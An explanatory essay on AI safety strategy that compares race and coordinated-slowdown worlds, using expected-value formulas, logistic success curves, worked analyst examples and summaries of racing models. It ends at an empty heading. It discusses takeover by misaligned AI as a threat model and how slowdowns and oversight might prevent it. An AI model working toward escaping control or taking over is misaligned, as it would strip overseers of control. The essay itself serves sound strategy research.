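# Planning AI safety for a race or for a coordinated slowdown: how the assumed world changes which work looks valuable

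## The two assumed worlds and why the choice matters

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, above all a permanent loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Those who work in it or fund it choose among training methods, monitoring tools, company policies, laws and treaties. Each choice depends on assumptions about the world in which the work would be used. One is whether the companies and states that build AI will race one another or agree to slow down, and changing that assumption can reverse which of two projects looks more valuable.

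Suppose a training method would make a company's most capable system much safer but delay its release by six months, and the nearest rival is three months behind. If only the company adopts the method, the rival will release three months before it, so the company probably won't use the method. If the American and Chinese governments instead agree that nobody may release a system of this kind without the method, and let inspectors check, every developer faces the same six-month delay, so using the method doesn't change who is ahead.

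The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises research notes for a leading AI company by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI. They reason in the same way, imagining that the company has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If the solution places little burden on developers, the company can give it away and its competitors will use it. If the burden is large, competitors who are racing hard will turn it down. The company then has to outpace them, stop them by regulation or sabotage, or push for an agreement under which everyone uses the solution despite the burden.

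### The basic terms

A race world is a future in which developers or states build ever more capable AI without a binding agreement to limit pace or risk. In a coordinated world, the main developers and states keep to an enforced agreement that limits how fast or how riskily they build it. Such an agreement may let development continue, but more slowly or under stricter conditions.

The training method in the example is technical safety work, meaning research and engineering to make AI systems do what people intend and not cause catastrophe. Its six months are a safety tax, the extra time, money or lost performance involved in making a system safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, explains the idea with cars in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Making a car safe costs money because it needs seat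 belts and airbags. Making AI safe may also take more computing power, which means longer training runs. He expects the delays to add up, since developers will probably have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people at everything) and may have to restart some training runs.

Lead time is how long the leading developer can slow down before a rival catches up. In the race version of the example, the method would have delayed the company by six months, but its lead time was only three, so the company didn't use it. With a nine-month lead, the company could have used the method once without a rival catching up, but not twice.

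Success here means that people build advanced AI, or hold it back, without humanity permanently losing control of its future. Leverage is how much one unit of effort, such as a year of one researcher's work, changes the probability of success. The year of work that produced the six-month method had almost no leverage in the race but may have had a great deal under the agreement.

### From no restraint to an international deal

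Most futures fall somewhere between a pure race and a full agreement. If nobody holds back, developers move at close to full speed and don't use a safety method that takes six months. A careful company with a nine-month lead can use the method and still release first. If one government slows its own industry, the companies under its law can no longer get ahead of each other by doing less safety work, but their lead over foreign rivals still limits how long they can spend on it. An international deal removes that limit too, for as long as the parties keep to it.

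Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders scenarios by the political will they require and gives rough estimates of the time available for safety work. Plan A, strong international cooperation, gives about ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D a small team inside a company has a little computing power and almost no lead time, and in Plan E hardly anyone makes an effort. His estimates of the risk that AI systems take over run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can check them against a record. The gap between a decade and a few months is more robust than the risk estimates.

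In July 2026 six authors, Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo among them, used the letters again in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a US president has to choose a course in 2029. There they stand for the following:

- Plan D, "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence): companies automate AI research and race through the resulting acceleration as fast as they can.
- Plan C, "Burn the Lead": the race with China goes on, but the leader gives up a few months of its lead for safety.
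- Plan B, "Fight China": the United States also sabotages Chinese AI projects to win itself more time.
- Plan A, "Verified Slowdown": the United States and China make a deal that each can check, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.
- Plan S, "Shut It All Down": governments halt the development of more capable AI indefinitely.

In Greenblatt's 2025 post, Plan B meant that the US government would secure a lead and use it for safety, but in *AI 2040* it means a campaign against a rival. It helps to check which meaning a writer intends when the term appears elsewhere.

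None of the five lettered plans is devoted to one government slowing its own industry. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's six authors, includes this option in a supplement as "Plan C+", in which domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months, without sabotage. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates of how long the period between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over would last under each plan. The estimates are about one year for Plan D, 1.1 years for Plan C, 1.5 years for Plan C+, two or three years for Plan B depending on whether the sabotage is physical, and about six years for Plan A.

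So the steps are very uneven. On these figures, domestic regulation allows about half a year more than an open race, and the six-month method alone would use up all of it. A method that adds three years would fit only under Plan A. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but the argument depends only on their rough order. They still show that asking only whether a safety method suits "a slowdown" is too coarse, because a two-month slowdown and a five-year one call for different research.

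### Forecasting, recommending and conditioning

Writers on AI strategy move between forecasting a world, recommending it, and conditioning on it, often within a page. Forecasting a world means saying how likely it is. Recommending it means saying that people should try to bring it about. Conditioning on it means judging an action as if that world were certain, whatever its actual probability.

Greenblatt has done all three without contradicting himself. He co-wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he forecasts that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but adds that pushing for something like it still seems worthwhile. In the research notes with Larsen, he conditions on Plan C, in which a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors, and the two consider what it should do with so little time.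 They call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice, and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly than that. Offering advice for this bad position doesn't mean they want anyone to be in it.

The AI Futures Project's two big scenarios differ in the same respect. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, was a forecast of a race that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The project presents *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Alexander, who wrote parts of both, calls the new one a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). According to Hamamoto, five of the authors consider Plan A less likely than Plan D, putting the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15% and the chance of Plan D at 25 to 50%.

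Even so, the scenario does not clearly separate its recommendations from its predictions. Richard Ngo, who commented on it while the authors were writing, objected that readers cannot tell which parts they should aim for and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo concedes to 80,000 Hours that the team could have been clearer. He says the main recommendations are recommendations and everything else is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them. Those predictions include things the authors dislike. For example, the US government in the scenario pays its citizens a dividend from the wealth that AI creates and pays foreigners much less. The authors favour a dividend and some foreign aid, but the unequal split is only what they think a real government would do.

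Planners can assume a world without taking a view on whether it should come about. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers a set of futures to plan with and carries a notice that it is "not a statement of policy". *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes work by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who take four possible futures and ask how people could reach a good outcome in each. They prefer the future in which humanity builds the means to halt AI development and then uses them, but a reader can reject that preference and still accept their analysis of the other three.

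Mixing up these acts leads to bad choices of work. Someone who takes Plan A for a forecast may start a ten-year research programme, believing there will be time to finish it. Someone who hears that a race is likely may make the opposite mistake and conclude that only work for a race makes sense. That does not follow, because the choice also depends on how much good each kind of work does in each world.

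### Three pillars that lean on one another

A simple model helps show why the value of a piece of work depends on its surroundings. In the model, humanity needs a total of 100 points to prevent anyone from deploying a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can. The points come from three pillars: technical research on alignment, careful decisions by the organisations able to deploy a dangerous system, and coordination between those organisations. A split of 33, 33 and 34 is enough, as is 90, 5 and 5. Success on one pillar can make up for weakness on another, up to a point. Every pillar needs at least a little, since even a cheap and easy solution does nothing until the leading developers adopt it.

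Strong success on the technical pillar would be a solution that exists before anyone can deploy AGI, is open to all and has no real drawbacks, so its safety tax is close to zero. Developers would adopt it even amid fierce competition and under mediocre leadership. Partial success would be a sound solution, such as the six-month method, that is ready some months or years after the first developer could deploy AGI. It helps only if that developer waits, which requires leaders who understand the danger and rivals who do not pressure them to deploy.

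Some invented numbers show how this affects a research programme's leverage. Suppose the programme would raise the technical pillar from 30 points to 40. If deployment decisions and coordination together stand at 20, the total rises from 50 to 60, which is failure either way. If they stand at 65, the total rises from 95 to 105, and the programme turns failure into success. If they stand at 80, the total is already 110 and humanity is safe without the programme. In practice nobody knows the totals, so we can only estimate how much the programme raises the probability of success, but that still depends on the other two pillars.

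Coordination likewise depends on research. One government could dominate AI, shut down every competing project and hold back its own system for ten years, but its researchers might still find no reliable alignment method and no test that would reveal a misaligned system. If public pressure then led the head of the project to persuade himself that the system was safe and deploy it, the delay would not have made it any safer.

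Progress on one pillar also helps the others. A tool that could reliably read an AI system's intentions would be a technical advance worth, say, 60 points. It would also make deployment decisions far easier, because anyone could see whether a system was aligned, and that might add another 60 points for little extra effort. Points are a crude measure, since nobody knows where the thresholds lie or whether half a success on coordination means anything definite.

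A more serious objection is to the assumption that one misaligned AGI means the end. Some researchers expect a more gradual course, in which people keep the first generation or two of such systems under control, learn from their failures and use them for alignment research. On that view, the bar of 100 points remains, but the deadline for reaching it can move. It comes later if early systems do useful safety research or convincingly demonstrate the danger, and sooner if a developer uses them mainly to build their successors faster.

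## How to calculate what an action is worth across both worlds

An action is worth the amount by which it raises the overall probability of success. Nobody knows whether a race or an agreement is coming, so that probability is an average of the chances of success in the two worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. A new training method can raise the average by improving the chance of success in one or both worlds, while a treaty negotiation can raise it by making the safer world more likely. Both gains are measured as changes in the same probability, so a funder can compare technical research with diplomacy.

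### The formula

Let P(race) and P(coordination) be the probabilities of the two worlds, which add up to 1. Let R be the probability of success in a race and C the probability of success under coordination. The overall probability of success is then P(race) × R + P(coordination) × C. If Δ stands for "the change in", the gain from an action is:

Gain = P(race) × ΔR + P(coordination) × ΔC + ΔP(coordination) × (C − R)

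The gain from an action is the sum of three terms. The first is the probability of a race times what the action adds to success in a race. The second is the probability of coordination times what the action adds to success under coordination. The third is the change the action makes to the probability of coordination times the difference in success between the two worlds (coordination minus race).

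Suppose the probability of coordination is 0.2, and the probability of success is 0.3 in a race and 0.7 under an agreement. Racing companies refuse the six-month training method, so its ΔR is 0. Under an agreement, the method raises the probability of success to 0.8, so it is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two percentage points of overall success. A treaty campaign that makes no AI system safer but raises the probability of coordination by five percentage points is worth 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.02, the same as the method.

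An action that changes both the odds within the worlds and the likelihood of the worlds has a further effect, the cross term, which equals ΔP(coordination) × (ΔC − ΔR). It arises because the action shifts probability between worlds whose odds it has also changed. If one organisation developed the training method and ran the treaty campaign, the cross term would add 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to a gain of 0.04. Most projects have much smaller effects. When each change is a percentage point or less, the cross term is around 0.0001 at most, and planners can ignore it.

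The same sum works for other ways of dividing up the future, and for more than two worlds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, applies it to scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each scenario, a planner needs both its probability and the expected impact of a strategy if the scenario comes true. The note calls this expected impact "leverage" and, unlike the definition used here, counts how good the future would be. It sets the probabilities aside to study leverage alone, which is useful, but a planner still needs them to decide what to do.

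### The success curve

ΔR and ΔC are hard to estimate directly, and assuming they are equal is usually a mistake. In the three-pillar model, ten points of research mattered only when the total was already close to 100. A real planner doesn't know the total, so the expected value of those ten points changes gradually with the planner's estimate of it, instead of jumping at a threshold.

Suppose success requires the quality of safety work to exceed the difficulty of the problem. The planner is unsure of the gap between them, so she spreads her belief over a range of values, with most of it near her best guess. A research advance shifts the whole range upwards, and the probability of success rises by the share of her belief that moves from "not enough" to "enough". That share is large if she expects the work to only just suffice or only just fall short. It is small if she is nearly sure of failure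 or nearly sure of success, because little of her belief is close to the threshold. Plotted against the quality of the work, the probability of success therefore forms an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function, which is simplest to handle through odds. If S is the probability of success, the odds are S / (1 − S), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

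L = ln(S / (1 − S)), which is the same as S = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes converting probabilities to log-odds as stretching out the probabilities near zero and one. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70.

The logistic curve is based on the assumption that a given piece of work adds a fixed amount, d, to the log-odds of success, whatever the starting odds. This lets an optimist and a pessimist agree on the size of an advance. A discovery that doubles the odds of success takes the optimist from 50% to 67% and the pessimist from 1% to about 2%, but d is 0.69 for both. Some writers treat log-odds as the quantity to maximise, but the formula above counts gains in probability, so d has to be converted back to a change in probability.

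The conversion needs one line of calculus. The derivative of L with respect to S is 1/S + 1/(1 − S), which equals 1 / (S(1 − S)). Turned upside down, this gives the slope of the success curve, dS/dL = S(1 − S), where the letter d in the fraction is only the sign for a derivative. For a small d, the gain in the probability of success is therefore:

ΔS ≈ d × S(1 − S)

The product S(1 − S) is largest at S = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls toward 0 as S approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of d = 0.1, which improves the odds by about 10.5%, at different starting values of S.

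| Success before | S(1 − S) | Gain by the approximation | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 points | 0.94 points |
| 30% | 0.21 | 2.10 points | 2.14 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.50 points | 2.50 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.90 points | 0.86 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.10 points | 0.09 points |

So the same work does about 25 times as much good at even odds as it does at 1% or 99%.

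*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit), gives an example from the flat bottom of the curve. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to help a company that is building trading drones with no serious idea of how to secure them. Amber thinks that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worthwhile. Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement makes them 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success is still 0.0% to one decimal place. She says that looking for improvements could make a lot of sense for a project that starts at 15%. The same fivefold improvement would raise that project's chance to 47%.

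Planners can also be at the flat top of the success curve, where success is almost certain and extra work adds little. *Senses of Alignment By Default* argues that aggressive regulation is unnecessary if market forces will align AI systems anyway, and that modest measures will fail if alignment takes a heroic effort. It calls the scenarios in which choices make the most difference "affectable worlds". On the success curve, these are the worlds where the odds of success are near even. A pessimist should therefore plan for worlds somewhat better than she expects, and an optimist for worlds somewhat worse, but neither should go past the middle of the curve, because extra work makes less difference there.

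### Two analysts with the same forecast

The following example uses invented numbers. Two analysts both put the probability of coordination at 0.15, which happens to be the top of the range that five authors of *AI 2040* gave for Plan A. Both are considering a research project with d = 0.1 in either world. They disagree only about the chances of success:

- Analyst 1 puts success at 0.30 in a race and 0.90 under coordination.
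- Analyst 2 puts it at 0.01 in a race and 0.50 under coordination.

For Analyst 1, the project adds 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.021 to the probability of success in a race. He multiplies this by the 0.85 probability of a race and gets 0.01785. Under coordination, the project adds only 0.1 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.009 because success is already likely, and multiplying by the 0.15 probability of coordination gives 0.00135. For Analyst 2, the project adds 0.00099 in a race and 0.025 under coordination, before she multiplies by the same two probabilities.

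| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research from the race world | 0.01785 | 0.00084 |
| Value of the research from the coordinated world | 0.00135 | 0.00375 |
| Total value of the research | 0.01920 | 0.00459 |
| Value of raising P(coordination) by one percentage point | 0.00600 | 0.00490 |

About 93% of the project's value to Analyst 1 comes from the race world. For Analyst 2, about 82% comes from the coordinated world. She thinks a race is nearly six times as likely, but she estimates that the research does 25 times as much good under coordination.

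The last row of the table gives the value of an action that does no research but makes coordination one percentage point more likely. For Analyst 1 this is worth 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.006, less than a third of what the research is worth. For Analyst 2 it is worth 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.0049, slightly more than the research. Such an action would have to raise the probability of coordination by 3.2 percentage points before Analyst 1 preferred it to the research, and by a little over 0.9 points before Analyst 2 did.

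They disagree more sharply about which research to do. Suppose they can split the project into one part that works only in a race and another that works only under an agreement, each with the full d = 0.1 in its own world. Analyst 1 values the race part 13 times as highly as the agreement part, while Analyst 2 values the agreement part more than four times as highly as the race part. If they ran a grant programme together, they could agree on the forecast and still disagree about which applications to fund.

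More evidence about the likelihood of coordination might not help them agree. Analyst 1 would attribute most of the research's value to the coordinated world only if the probability of coordination were above 70%, while Analyst 2 would do so at anything above about 4%. Even if they shared a forecast between those figures, they would still disagree about which world most of the value comes from.

Both analysts hold realistic views. *Success without dignity* takes a view close to Analyst 1's. It argues that luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover, that humanity isn't stuck at the bottom of the success curve, and that extra effort is most valuable when things could go many different ways. Greenblatt's estimate that takeover risk is much lower under Plan A than under Plan E also fits this view. Coral's opinion of the drone company resembles Analyst 2's opinion of a race.

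### Which estimates decide the answer

Analyst 2's conclusion depends heavily on her 1% estimate of the chance of success in a race. If she raised it to about 4.6%, the race would account for half of the research's value, and at 5% it would account for slightly more than half. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, since there are no similar cases to count. Claiming that only the coordinated world matters for research therefore requires confidence that the chance of success in a race is no more than a few percent, not just general pessimism about a race.

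Analyst 1 has more room for error. With success under coordination at 0.90, his estimate of success in a race would have to fall from 30% to about 1.6% before most of the value came from the coordinated world. But his preference for research over raising the probability of coordination is less secure, because it also depends on d, which nobody has measured for any research programme. If the project's d were 0.03 in both worlds instead of 0.1, the project would be worth 0.0058 to him, slightly less than the extra percentage point in the probability of coordination.

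The exact shape of the curve matters less. If the analysts' uncertainty followed a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, and the research produced the same small shift in both worlds, Analyst 1's race share would be about 92% instead of 93%, and Analyst 2's coordinated share would be about 73% instead of 82%. The normal curve flattens out less quickly at the bottom, so a nearly hopeless race keeps a little more of its value.

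A single probability of success for each world can also leave out information that affects the choice. "30% in a race" might mean that the contest would be close and safety work could decide it, or that alignment is either easy or nearly impossible and Analyst 1 doesn't know which. Suppose he thinks there is a 29% chance that the problem is easy, with success at 98%, and a 71% chance that it is very hard, with success at 2%. The average is still about 30%, but in both cases he is on a flat part of the curve, where research changes the probability of success very little. If the project adds 0.1 to the log-odds in each case, it raises the probability of success in a race by about 0.002 instead of 0.021. Its total value to him falls from 0.019 to about 0.003, so raising the probability of coordination by one point, still worth 0.006, becomes the better choice. Two people who both say "30%" can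 therefore have good reason to disagree about research, and to find out whether they do, they have to ask each other which possibilities they averaged to get that figure.

### Costs, crowding and interactions

The example assumes that one research project takes the same resources as raising the probability of coordination by one percentage point. Nobody knows how much either takes, and the answer depends on who is doing the work. An interpretability researcher, who studies what goes on inside AI systems, may be able to produce d = 0.1 over a career but have no influence on any treaty, while a diplomat may be in the opposite position. Forethought's comparison of timelines finds a similar difference. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on shorter timelines, while money has more leverage on somewhat longer ones because new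 projects take time to absorb it. The formula gives the value of a change in success or in the probability of coordination, but each person has to estimate how much change they can bring about.

Effort also has diminishing returns. Suppose every doubling of the number of safety researchers adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Then one more researcher in a field of 100 adds about 0.007, and one more in a field of 1,000 adds about 0.0007. Dividing the whole field's contribution by its headcount would overstate what the next recruit adds. In the field of 1,000, it gives 0.005 per person, which is about seven times too high.

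Diminishing returns change what the analysts should recommend. On the simple sum, Analyst 1 would put everyone on research for a race, because it is worth 13 times as much as research for a slowdown. But if returns follow the doubling rule and the chances of success stay roughly where they were, each new recruit to race research adds less than the one before, and once race researchers outnumber the others by 13 to 1, the next person adds as much on either side. The best division of researchers then matches the division of value, which is 93% for a race and 7% for a slowdown for Analyst 1, and 18% and 82% for Analyst 2. Either analyst might find that the field is already more lopsided than that. If more than 93% of researchers were already working on a race, for example, Analyst 1's next grant should go to research for a slowdown.

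The value of one action also depends on which others are taken. Suppose a large campaign raises the probability of coordination from 0.15 to 0.45. For Analyst 2, the value of the research project rises from 0.0046 to 0.0118, because the world in which it works is now three times as likely. For Analyst 1, it falls from 0.0192 to 0.0156, because the world in which he most needs the research is now less likely. So Analyst 2 has a reason to fund the campaign and the research together, while for Analyst 1 each reduces the need for the other. This interaction is the cross term again, and it's no longer small when the probability changes by 30 percentage points.

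Some technical work affects more than one term of the formula. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists ways to use AI labour to gain time for safety work, including designing hardware and algorithms to check whether parties are keeping to an agreement. Such tools might make an agreement more likely and also make it work better once it exists. Technical work can also make coordination less likely. If a reassuring research result persuaded governments that they didn't need an agreement, and the probability of coordination fell by two percentage points, Analyst 1 would lose 0.012 of the 0.019 he hoped to gain. Analyst 2 would lose 0.0098, more than twice what the research was worth to her.

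The formula also counts every success as equally good. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because the earlier date carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. On those figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Success might likewise be worth more under coordination than in a race. If it were worth 1.4 times as much, raising the probability of coordination by one point would be worth about 0.0096 to Analyst 1 instead of 0.006, which is still only half as much as the research. For Analyst 2, coordination would move further ahead of research, at about 0.0069 against 0.0061.

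The assumption that d is the same in both worlds is the most likely to be wrong, because racing developers may not use the research. If d stayed at 0.1 under coordination but fell to about 0.026 in a race, Analyst 1 would value the research no more than the extra percentage point of coordination. If d in a race fell to zero, as it would for a method that every racing company refused, he would value the research at 0.00135, less than a quarter of the value of that percentage point. Analyst 2's estimate would barely change, because she already expected so little from research in a race.

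## What a race does to safety research

A safety method that works will only help if researchers finish it while developers can still use it, and if the developers whose systems determine the outcome accept its drawbacks. A race makes these conditions harder to meet. It can also leave researchers with fewer colleagues and less computing power to develop the method.

### Where a race can stop a result

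A race may leave too little time to finish safety research and apply it. In an open race, Lifland expects about a year between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over. A two-year project that needs the first kind of system would not finish before the second kind exists. A ten-month project would leave developers about two months to test the method on their own systems and build it into training.

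A finished method can still fail because its safety tax is too high, as the six-month training method did. Even if a company has enough lead time to use the method, a careless rival might catch up for some other reason and release first. The method would then have made the company's own system safer but not the rival's, which is the more dangerous of the two.

A safety method can have fairly good odds at each step and still be unlikely to affect the outcome. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of finishing it in time, the leading company then has a 50% chance of accepting the burden of using it, and a company that accepts has a 60% chance of building the system that decides the outcome. The method then has an 18% chance of passing all three steps. If passing them adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success, the method adds about 0.018 on average. Analyst 1, the optimist about a race, stopped preferring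 research to an extra percentage point of coordination when that average fell to 0.026.

Competition also affects how much safety research developers do. They run safety experiments and train new models on the same chips, and many of the same engineers can do either job. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn's model of firms racing to AGI. In that model, according to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

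Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing undermines the safety research it relies on. Many people who want their country to race accept that a misaligned AGI could take over. They usually answer that developers should solve alignment first and then build only aligned systems, which requires safety research to succeed in time. But racers give up some safety for speed, which makes that success less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite a report that OpenAI never gave its "superalignment" team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and note that the company disbanded the team in 2024. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that competition was the reason. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race to the bottom on safety regulation as well as safety practices.

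Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves set out a serious argument on the other side. Alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones and because strong models can do some of the research. Slowing AI down would then slow safety research too. Whether this favours a race depends on what is holding researchers back. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months instead of every twelve. Researchers get strong models sooner but have a third of the time to study each one before the next. The faster pace helps if today's models are too weak for them to learn anything useful from, but hurts if they already have models they don't understand.

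### How racing teams choose their precautions

A team may cut its precautions even when it fully understands the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

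Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins however careful it is, but when µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

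Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 that both start at s = 0.8, neither knowing how capable it or its rival is. If one team goes down to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But it also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, and the same is true for the other team, so both keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, as it did at the start, but the risk of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%.

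When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the general rule is s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by skimping on safety. With five teams instead of two, s falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. Lower enmity raises s, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks to beat it.

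Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
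| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions far enough to discourage the runner-up. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1 between them, it cuts them to s = 0.1. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks to compensate, and even the strongest cuts its precautions because it can't tell how far ahead it is. Which of these two situations is worse depends on µ and e. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took a gamble.

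The model contains no safety research, but it could be represented as a new method that halves the amount each unit of precautions takes off a team's score. This is mathematically the same as doubling µ, since skill then counts for twice as much relative to precautions. With two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1), this lower safety tax reduces the risk from 50% to zero if no team knows any team's capability, from 67% to 33% if each team knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% if everything is public.

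### When racers spend the gain on speed

A different kind of advance makes each system less dangerous without making precautions any easier, and its benefit can be lost. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a scenario in which a breakthrough lets developers align many of their AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance. Every company hears about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, this usually cancels only part of the benefit, but racing companies have an extra reason to take risks because a riskier system may beat a rival's.

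The two-team example can show how this happens. Suppose research removes 20% of the danger that remains at any level of precautions. At s = 0.5, the risk of disaster would then be 40% instead of 50%. But cutting precautions by 0.01 now adds only 0.008 to the risk, while it improves the chance of winning by as much as before. Winning is also worth more because it is more likely to end well. So both teams cut precautions further, until s = 0.25, where the risk is 60%. The table gives the results for other amounts of research.

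| Danger removed by research | Risk if teams stayed at s = 0.5 | Precautions they choose | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 0.39 | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 20% |

The risk rises as research removes more of the danger, up to one third. Beyond that, the teams have no precautions left to cut, so more research lowers the risk, but it has to remove over half of the danger before the teams are safer than they were without it. If an inspector could hold both teams at s = 0.5, the actual risks would be those in the second column, and even a small advance would reduce them.

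*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), the tool in the puzzle, lets users explore a fuller model in which companies choose how much safety to give up for performance. A company can reach a performance boundary, where any further improvement is too expensive. A careless company may already be at this boundary, in which case it can't turn extra safety into performance, so a safety advance always lowers the risk. A somewhat careful company operates well below the boundary and has room to take more risks, so only a very large advance is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety advance could raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and considers this highly unlikely in practice. The rise from 50% to 67% in the table is therefore an extreme case, and racers will more plausibly cancel only part of the benefit by taking more risks.

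The same pattern appears between states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Making the technology safer can at first raise the total risk, because a state that would have waited or chosen a milder version now deploys a more dangerous one. Past a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the risk. Bitter rivals reach that level sooner because they are already willing to deploy the riskiest versions. Greater enmity therefore makes safety research more reliable at reducing risk, though it never makes the race safer overall.

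Stafford and colleagues also find that the state most tempted to cut corners on safety may be the one slightly behind. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can compete without cutting corners. But a capable state slightly behind a rival it hates can win only by taking the risk, and that may push the leader to take more risks too.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes a safety tax in its model of how developers produce safety. A developer divides its resources between safety and performance, and the safety it gets is A × X^α × p^(−θ). X is what it spends on safety, p is its system's performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The safety tax, θ, determines how much safety falls as performance rises. If θ is 0.5, a system with four times the performance is only half as safe for the same safety spending.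 If α is also 0.5, the developer has to quadruple that spending to restore the original level of safety. So a method that was good enough for last year's system can fall short on a more capable one this year, even if the developer is just as careful.

In the same paper, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that subsidising the more careful developers doesn't reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. Otherwise, the subsidy mostly helps one developer compete against others like it.

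### An experiment with 338 people

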